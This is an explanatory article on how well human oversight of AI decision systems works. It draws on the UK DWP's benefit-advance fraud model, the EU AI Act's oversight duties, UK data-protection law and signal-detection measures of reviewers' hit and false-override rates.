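# How well does human oversight keep AI systems aligned with human values?

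## What is human oversight of AI, and which values should it protect?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and stepping in to prevent or correct harm. The person assigned is called an overseer or reviewer. Examples include a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan and a controller who watches a fleet of driverless cars from a remote office. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and public agencies often respond to worries about a system by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. People who rely on oversight expect the overseer to notice when an output is wrong, unfair or unsuited to the case, and to have the power to act on it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto trace this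 expectation through EU technology law, where legislators add people to automated processes to promote safety, legitimacy and trust. They doubt that a person's presence delivers any of these by default.

### An advance on a benefit claim

In Britain, people who apply for Universal Credit, a state benefit, can request an advance if they cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, requests that the model rates as high risk go to an employee, who reviews the available evidence and approves or declines each one. The employee does not see the risk score or learn that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in control cases to counter reviewers' bias. If neither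 the model nor another fraud control flags a request, it goes through automatically.

DWP describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard", but it covers only the referred requests. This is easy to miss in the department's assurance that there is always a human decision. DWP gives the same assurance about newer projects. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of AI to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff again making all the decisions.

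The employee does case review, the human scrutiny of single outputs or actions while a system is in use. Approving a request that the model rated as high risk is an override, a decision to replace or reject the system's output. But DWP had already made several choices before the employee saw any request. It stopped requiring every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance, and introduced targeted checks instead. It chose to predict fraud, to train the model on past advances, and to set a risk threshold at which a request needs a second look. Design-stage review is scrutiny of choices like these, covering a system's purpose, data, objective and tests before anyone uses it. An employee who thinks the threshold is too low can approve individual requests, but this doesn't change the threshold.

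Auditors can also review decisions afterwards. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, recognises all three moments but treats oversight during operation as the most consequential, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. That is true for the single claimant, but a badly chosen objective produces the same mistake in thousands of cases, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time may never notice the pattern.

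### A working definition

Researchers long used the term "human oversight" loosely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition from a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work is often distributed across an organisation, and it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

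For oversight to be deliberate rather than a matter of luck, an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. This matters for chatbots because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), much of the overseeing falls to users, whom providers advise to check important information for themselves. It is valuable when these users happen to catch errors, but nobody has assigned or prepared them to do so.

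Because oversight is "distributed", no single person has to see everything. An operator may watch individual outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over months. But each may assume that another is watching. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that designating two overseers risked diffusing responsibility between them.

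To "monitor" a system is to compare what it does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Overseers need the right cues, and they have to notice them and interpret them correctly. To "intervene" can mean correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case, or retraining or redesigning the system. Overseers can do this only if they understand that something is wrong and have the control to change it. Gaube and colleagues write of an illusion of human control when an organisation gives people the responsibility without the control. The word "effective" is meant to exclude such cases.

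### Where the overseer stands

A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system run and can interrupt it. The DWP employee who reviews a referred advance is in the loop, because the department pays nothing until someone decides. Nobody is in the loop for requests that pass automatically, though the department sends reviewers a random sample of those the model rated low risk, partly to find out what the model misses.

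*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off between approving every output and watching the system. Approving every output gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many outputs to review. Watching keeps the system fast but relies on the person staying alert, and alertness fades. The same work adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results, and so learns of harm to individuals late.

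Baum and Laux (2026) draw the line more strictly in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They define a person as in the loop when the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and on the loop when the process would run anyway but the person can prevent or change the result. They count only the on-the-loop role as oversight, since an overseer stands outside the chain of decision and corrects it. A DWP employee who decides a referred request is therefore part of the decision process, and somebody else would have to oversee it. Common usage is looser and treats approval of each output as one form of oversight. The strict definition does explain why a required signature may protect nobody, since the signatory can provide it without looking at the evidence.

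Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers to account for its different roles. In the real-time layer, a person halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before they do damage, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and change the system or the organisation around it, for example by retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer, for example, might order that a model be retrained in response to patient reports.

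All three have rough counterparts in the benefits case. The employee provides real-time oversight. DWP's analysts provide systemic oversight by comparing referral rates between groups of claimants and retraining the model if they find a problem. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, oversees compliance. It looked into possible nationality bias in the model. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA took no further action after DWP shared classified material with it indicating that nationality is not among the model's risk factors.

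The layers depend on one another. DWP's employees do not know which cases the model sent, so they cannot report that it keeps sending the wrong ones, and only the systemic layer can detect this.

### Three standards of success

Gaube and colleagues rank three ways an overseer can reduce harm by how much they demand of the person. The least demanding is handover, in which the person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that detects a conflict between income records and a claimant's declaration, alerts an official and hands over the case. The official has to be ready and well informed, but does not have to discover the problem. Handover can fail because the system may have no mechanism for recognising that it cannot handle a case.

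Error detection requires more of the overseer, who must tell wrong outputs from right ones presented in the same form and decide whether to override the system. A DWP employee meets this standard by finding that a request flagged as high risk comes from an honest claimant.

The most demanding is synergy, which researchers also call complementarity, in which the overseer corrects enough wrong outputs and leaves enough right ones alone that person and machine together do better than either would alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. If a doctor reviews 100 of the tool's diagnoses, corrects five of its ten errors and wrongly changes six of its ninety correct answers, patients end up with 89 correct diagnoses instead of 90. Measuring oversight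 therefore requires both the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects (the hit rate) and the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes (the false-override rate).

### The values at stake

So far "harm" has stood for whatever oversight should prevent. In practice laws and institutions expect overseers to protect several different things:

- Safety and accuracy: the system should not injure people or get their cases wrong.
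- Equal treatment: errors and burdens should not fall more heavily on some groups without good reason.
- Attention to the individual case: somebody should consider circumstances that the data leave out, and the person affected should be able to argue back.
- Accountability: an identifiable person or body should have to explain a decision and answer for it.
- Democratic control: the public and its representatives should be able to decide whether and how the state uses such a system at all.

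The benefits case shows how these values can conflict. DWP has favourable evidence on accuracy. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that reviewers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's referrals as in a random comparison sample. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 and argues that checking all of them would burden every legitimate claimant. Targeting spares most people a check and concentrates the checks on the rest.

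The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Reviewers declined the referred requests of both groups at about the same rate, so referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both. By that measure, the model treats the groups alike. But these figures also imply that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to have a request referred that a reviewer then approved. Which measure should define equal treatment is a question of values, and reviewers can't settle it by reading a single file more closely. The disparity is compatible with the IMA's finding, since other claim characteristics can correlate with nationality. The model failed more clearly on age. It was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP said it would retrain the model.

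In these figures, "correct" means that a reviewer refused the payment. If the reviewers and the model are wrong about the same honest claimants, those mistakes are counted as correct.

Considering each case individually takes time. The median delay was zero days for requests that no fraud control selected and one day for those that the model referred and a reviewer approved. A day is short, but these people asked for money because they could not wait. A more thorough review would presumably take longer.

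Accountability and democratic control conflict more directly with fraud prevention. DWP withholds the model's architecture, training data and scale of use under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and disclosing them could help fraudsters. Parliament has had some influence. DWP committed to publishing analysis of bias after the Public Accounts Committee criticised it for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. This is institutional oversight, in which public bodies and procedures control whether and how a system is used, as distinct from the review of single outputs. It has been patchy. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed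 by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures and stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The answer seems to depend on the word "directly". If so, the department is using the presence of a person between the model and the investigation as a reason not to report on the model.

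### Two ways to misjudge a machine

DWP hides the risk score from reviewers to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who opens a file marked "high risk" may read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when following it would give a better result. People do both, as In-Mind notes, so a general instruction to trust the system less, or more, is likely to replace one kind of error with the other.

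Hiding the score from reviewers keeps their judgement independent, but it also gives them less information. The EDPS instead recommends that systems show overseers a confidence score and a clear rationale so that they can judge how reliable an output is.

Critics of human oversight raise objections that go beyond the design of any one interface. They argue that overseers share the machine's blind spots, so they tend to miss the errors they are there to catch. They also argue that overseers cannot keep up, because AI systems produce too much, act too fast or work at a level of expertise that overseers lack.

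## What does the law ask of a human overseer?

Lawmakers in many countries already rely on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child protection. Green sorted the documents by the principle each emphasises and found three approaches.

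Twenty of the 41, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes on its own. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many countries have copied. Kenya and South Africa prohibit "solely" automated decisions by default, while Brazil allows them but protects the person affected. Twelve of the twenty include a right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

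Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion over it in each case. When officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended a tool that scores reports of child neglect, they pointed out that supervisors remain free to disagree with it. Ten of the 14 documents concern risk tools that Green included because they were controversial, so the count can't be used to estimate how common this approach is in law generally.

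The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". Washington State, for example, lets its agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green drew three conditions from them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's recommendation.

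These approaches differ considerably in what they demand. If a ban on solely automated decisions is read literally, an agency can get around it by having an employee click "approve". Requiring meaningful review is meant to prevent this, but Green argues that even this requirement legitimises flawed systems.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Green placed the draft of the EU's AI Act in the "meaningful" group. The final Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI for robot-assisted surgery. The Act divides the duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer is whoever uses it, such as an employer that buys CV-sorting software.

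Article 14 covers what the provider must build. Paragraph 1 of the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The article does not define "effectively".

Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Fundamental rights include equal treatment, but the aims do not include democratic control over whether to use a system at all.

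Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A maker of CV-sorting software might design a screen that shows a recruiter the full CV before a rejection goes out, or it might tell employers to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections.

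Paragraph 4 describes the overseer. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
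- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The overseer must be able to do these things, but the article does not require anyone to do them a certain number of times or with a certain result. It also does not generally require a human in the loop. A recruiter on the loop may be enough if that suits the risk.

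The article mentions automation bias, so legislators knew about this central weakness of human oversight, but the duty they attached to it is narrow. Providers have to help overseers stay aware of the bias. They do not have to reduce it or find out whether awareness changes what overseers do, so a provider might argue that a warning on the recruiter's screen is enough. The article has no matching clause on algorithm aversion.

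Paragraph 5 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement where it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, fields in which a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

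### The deployer's side

A well-designed interface achieves little without a suitable person using it, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system as it runs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

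Neither article puts a legal duty on the overseer personally. The provider has to make oversight possible, and the deployer has to staff it. The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case. If an employer assigned one trained recruiter to oversee thousands of rejections a day, a regulator or court would have to decide whether that recruiter had the "necessary support".

EU legislators relaxed a related duty in 2026. Article 4 had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change the duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems.

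### When the duties apply

The same regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Many of the duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. Legislators said the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

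| Type of system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Not directly; separate requirements under machinery law are due by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
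| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The wait is 16 months longer than planned for the Annex III uses and 12 months longer for AI in products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

Under the exemption for existing systems, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. CV-sorting software that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years if only private employers use it. The exemption's effect will depend on how often developers change their designs and which changes regulators treat as significant.

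Product rules leave two further gaps to watch. The Commission must add the AI Act's design requirements, including those on human oversight, to machinery law, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to add. For other products in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. It can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14.

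### Standards that are still missing

The Act's wording is so general that much depends on technical standards. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A standard on oversight could clarify what "effectively" means in practice, for instance by describing how to test an interface with its intended users.

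When the European Union adopted the postponement in July 2026, these standards were still delayed. According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission should have supporting measures in place well before the new dates. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. Guidelines on the overlap with product law are due by 1 August 2027, but the amended provision sets no deadline for those on oversight. Providers preparing now have to interpret the articles themselves.

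### Decisions without a human

Data-protection law already applies, and it addresses oversight through the rights of the people affected. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. For example, a bank's software might reject a loan application without anyone looking at it. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

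Article 14 of the AI Act is about whether a person can correct the system. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if no person took part in the decision, so the quality of any human involvement matters. Guidance from European data-protection authorities requires the involvement to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

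The UK has since put a similar test into legislation through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This factor does not fully define meaningful involvement.

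Article 22C provides safeguards for people affected by significant decisions that are solely automated. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026 and include rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome.

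In the benefit advances described earlier, a DWP employee who examines the evidence without seeing the model's risk score, and who is free to approve the request, is probably meaningfully involved. If so, a claimant whom that employee refuses cannot rely on Article 22C. The model selects requests for referral automatically, but a referral that delays payment by a day may not be significant enough to count as a decision in its own right. The claimant's protection then depends heavily on how well the employee does the job, and also on any rights under other laws.

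This gives organisations a reason to describe their reviewers' involvement as meaningful, and the people affected cannot easily check. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, addressed both problems in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It found that people often do not know that AI is being used in a way that affects them. It also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. An overseer normally works for the deployer and so shares this disadvantage.

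The committee wrote that, for automated decisions, "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make human involvement meaningful. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises the committee's proposed standard: a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick is chief scientific adviser to a UK government department but was writing in a personal capacity. From an engineering perspective, he adds that the reviewer must also have the permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. By the committee's standard, hiding the risk score from DWP's staff looks like a strength.

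The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants ministers to clarify and strengthen the UK GDPR rules, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the announcement that accompanied its report. It also called for a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions. These recommendations do not change the current legal test. The government had two months to reply, and the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

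### What counts as proof

Under the AI Act, a provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. For most of the stand-alone uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. The documentation must cover the oversight measures, but Article 14 does not require the provider to measure reviewers' hit rate or false-override rate. A provider could try to show compliance with a clear interface, good instructions, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, without testing the arrangement on realistic errors. An authority might decide that such a system is not "effectively" overseen, since the word is open to interpretation. The question will remain uncertain until standards, guidelines or court rulings settle it.

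The UK test has no numerical threshold either, but Huq suggests that an older part of English law may require public bodies to gather evidence. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He thought the council had too little time to select pupils for those schools, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had not done enough to find out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' cooperation. A public authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for its decision.

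Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official decision, those steps should include asking whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more heavily the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out. By the same reasoning, an authority that justifies its use of AI by pointing to its reviewers could need some grounds for believing that they catch errors, although Huq's argument concerns the system and not the reviewers.

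This would be a modest check even if judges accepted it. The authority decides what to look into, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is sufficient and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it may adopt the algorithm.

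## How can we tell whether oversight works?

The European Data Protection Supervisor calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. A checklist covers features such as a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time, and researchers record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Such tests are expensive and their results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update, but checklists do not measure what overseers do at all.

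### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory is a framework for studying how people make decisions from noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to separate an overseer's sensitivity from their response bias, which a simple accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence.

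When a radiologist checks a program's readings of scans, some correct readings look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. She will therefore make mistakes whatever level of suspicion she requires before overriding the program. Sharper images might raise her sensitivity. Fear of blame for a missed tumour would instead change her response bias, so she would override the program more often, correcting more of its errors but also rejecting more of its correct readings.

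Researchers estimate an overseer's sensitivity, d′, and her threshold for overriding, c, from the share of wrong outputs she corrects (the hit rate, h) and the share of right outputs she changes (the false-override rate, f). The formulas are d′ = Z(h) − Z(f) and c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)], where Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A higher c means she requires stronger evidence before overriding. If she corrects 60% of wrong outputs and changes 5% of right ones, d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 0.7.

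Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different errors. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who used the exploration tools needed about as much as people working alone. Participants with more task knowledge were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed to say so. These were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result is only weak evidence about professionals.

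A high hit rate can also make a poor overseer look good, because it doesn't measure how often the overseer rejects good outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models oversaw restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's criteria. Together the models rejected more than 99% of the bad recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the good ones, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them.

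### From two rates to an error rate

Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases and a person reviews every output. The person corrects a share h of the wrong outputs, which leaves e(1 − h) of all cases wrong. Right outputs make up the other 1 − e, and the person wrongly changes a share f of those. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 100 errors. The overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5% corrects 60 of them and leaves 40, but also spoils 45 of the 900 right outputs. That makes 85 errors, so her review lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.5%.

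Now suppose the provider improves the system until only 2% of its outputs are wrong, or 20 in 1,000. She corrects 12 of those errors and leaves eight, but she also spoils 49 of the 980 right outputs. That leaves 57 errors, or 5.7%, nearly three times as many as without her. She is as skilled as before, but she has fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil. Even if she corrected all 20 errors, the 49 she introduced would be more than the system makes on its own.

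Review lowers the error rate only if corrections outnumber new errors, which means eh > (1 − e)f, or:

h/f > (1 − e)/e

Her ratio of h to f is 12, so she does more good than harm as long as the system's error rate is above about 7.7%. For review to help, the ratio must be above 9 if the system is wrong 10% of the time, and above 49 if it is wrong 2% of the time. The doctors in In-Mind's example, whose review made a diagnostic tool slightly less accurate, had a ratio of 7.5 when they needed more than 9.

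An overseer can adapt by overriding more or less readily. The table uses the standard bell-curve model and varies her threshold for overriding while holding her sensitivity constant.

| Hit rate | False-override rate | Errors after review if the system is wrong 10% of the time | Errors after review if the system is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 17% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 60% | 5% | 8.5% | 5.7% |
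| 33% | 1% | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| 12% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 1.9% |

In this example, she does best with the weaker system by overriding it somewhat less often than she did at first. With the better system, she helps only if she hardly ever overrides it, and then she lowers the error rate by just over 0.1 percentage points. To help more, she would need higher sensitivity, for instance from evidence that the system lacks.

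The break-even condition treats every error as equally harmful and ignores the cost and delay of review. It also assumes that h and f are fixed, although an overseer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one. When there are more than two possible answers, she might recognise a wrong diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one, so h must count only the errors she corrects, not every error she notices. It must also be measured on the errors this particular system makes, because a reviewer who tends to fail on the same cases as the system will correct few of them.

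The relevant e is the error rate among the cases a person reviews, and an organisation can raise it by choosing cases that are more likely to contain errors. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 200 errors, and the system can pick out 1,000 uncertain cases that contain 100 of those errors. If the same overseer reviews only these 1,000 cases, the total number of errors falls from 200 to 185, but if she reviews all 10,000, it rises to 570.

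### When one error does more harm

Missing an error can do much more harm than causing one with a wrong override. Let k be the harm of a wrong override divided by the harm of a missed error. The condition then becomes h/f > k(1 − e)/e.

A tool might clear head scans as free of bleeding and be wrong about 2% of them. A wrong override leads to an unnecessary second scan, while a missed bleed can kill. If the missed bleed is ten times as bad, k is 0.1 and the required ratio falls from 49 to 4.9. The overseer with a ratio of 12 is then worth having, even though she raises the number of errors from 20 to 57 per 1,000 scans. If a wrong override instead did ten times as much harm as a missed error, even a system that was wrong 10% of the time would require a ratio above 90.

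Many systems produce both false positives and false negatives, so evaluators have to count each type separately. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) set the harm of a false negative, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, at 1 and weight a false positive relative to that. They also show how to find the range of weights for which the evidence favours one arrangement over another. An evaluator can publish that range and leave the choice of weight, which is a value judgement, to someone with the authority to make it.

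### What override rates leave out

Agencies often know how many outputs their staff override, but this rate alone doesn't show whether staff are judging outputs independently or rubber-stamping them. The override rate is eh + (1 − e)f, which comes to 10.5% for the overseer above and a system that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who overrode 10.5% of outputs at random would have the same rate but would raise errors from 10% to 18.4%. A rate near zero could come from a reviewer who isn't paying attention or from a system that is almost always right.

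*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence on risk scores in courts, found that judges often override the tools but that there is little evidence on when this makes decisions better or worse. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) criticises evaluations that treat every departure from an algorithm as a failure. The algorithm draws on far more past cases, but the judge may know things about the present case that the data leave out. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the question of when the judge should follow the prediction the "override problem".

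To measure h and f, an evaluator needs cases where they know the right answer independently of the overseer. DWP's fairness figures for benefit advances don't meet this requirement, because DWP treats the reviewer's own decision as the right answer.

Good systems also make few errors, which makes it hard to measure how often overseers catch them. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain about 20 errors. An overseer who catches 12 of the 20 has a measured hit rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Evaluators can plant errors to get a larger sample, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Chen and colleagues always kept the evidence against a bad recommendation on screen, so their near-perfect hit rates are little evidence of how well people catch errors that are harder to see.

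### Unfairness that no single file shows

Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs among the errors that an overseer should detect, but someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Standards that compare groups are hard to apply to one case at a time. Suppose CV-sorting software wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women. Any one of the rejected women might also have been rejected at the men's rate, so a recruiter can't detect the disparity from her file alone. Detecting it requires counting wrong rejections across many applicants, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness to longer-term monitoring.

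Review can also create a disparity between groups. Suppose the software is wrong about 10% of applicants in each of two equally large groups. The recruiter corrects 60% of the errors in both, but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs in one group and 8% in the other. The overall error rate falls to 8.5%, as in the earlier example. It falls to 5.8% in the first group but rises to 11.2% in the second, whose members would be better off without the recruiter. This can happen without hostility. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) notes that decision-makers may assess one group less well because they lack the knowledge to judge its members.

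Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority applicants as its own test of fairness, and ask whether the employer's overseer would be bound by that test. If the provider and the overseer apply different standards, they will disagree about which outputs are errors, and any hit rate will depend on whose standard the evaluator adopts.

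### Person, machine and both together

The formula compares the machine alone with the machine plus an overseer, but a full evaluation also includes the person alone. In the In-Mind example, doctors using the tool do nine percentage points better than unaided doctors but one point worse than the tool alone. A hospital would have a reason to buy the tool and a reason not to have doctors review its output in this way.

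Evaluators need all three comparisons because success in one does not guarantee success in another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict better than judges when tested alone and still fail to improve their decisions, for example because judges disregard it.

Evaluators can compare people deciding alone with people aided by a machine by randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in a trial with bail judges in Wisconsin. A person still makes every decision, so this is possible even where the law forbids full automation. But this design doesn't show how well the machine would decide alone, which evaluators need to know to tell whether the overseer adds anything. Although they can work out what the machine would have recommended in each case, they often can't find out what would have happened if that recommendation had been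 followed.

### Outcomes nobody sees

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty, which arises when human decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. Evaluators can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in their records.

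*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a gap in the data that D'Amour encountered while consulting for a microlending company. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no repayment data when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved. The lender could therefore see defaults, which mainly harm the lender, but not wrongful refusals, which mainly harm applicants. An evaluation that counted only recorded errors would make an overly cautious overseer look good.

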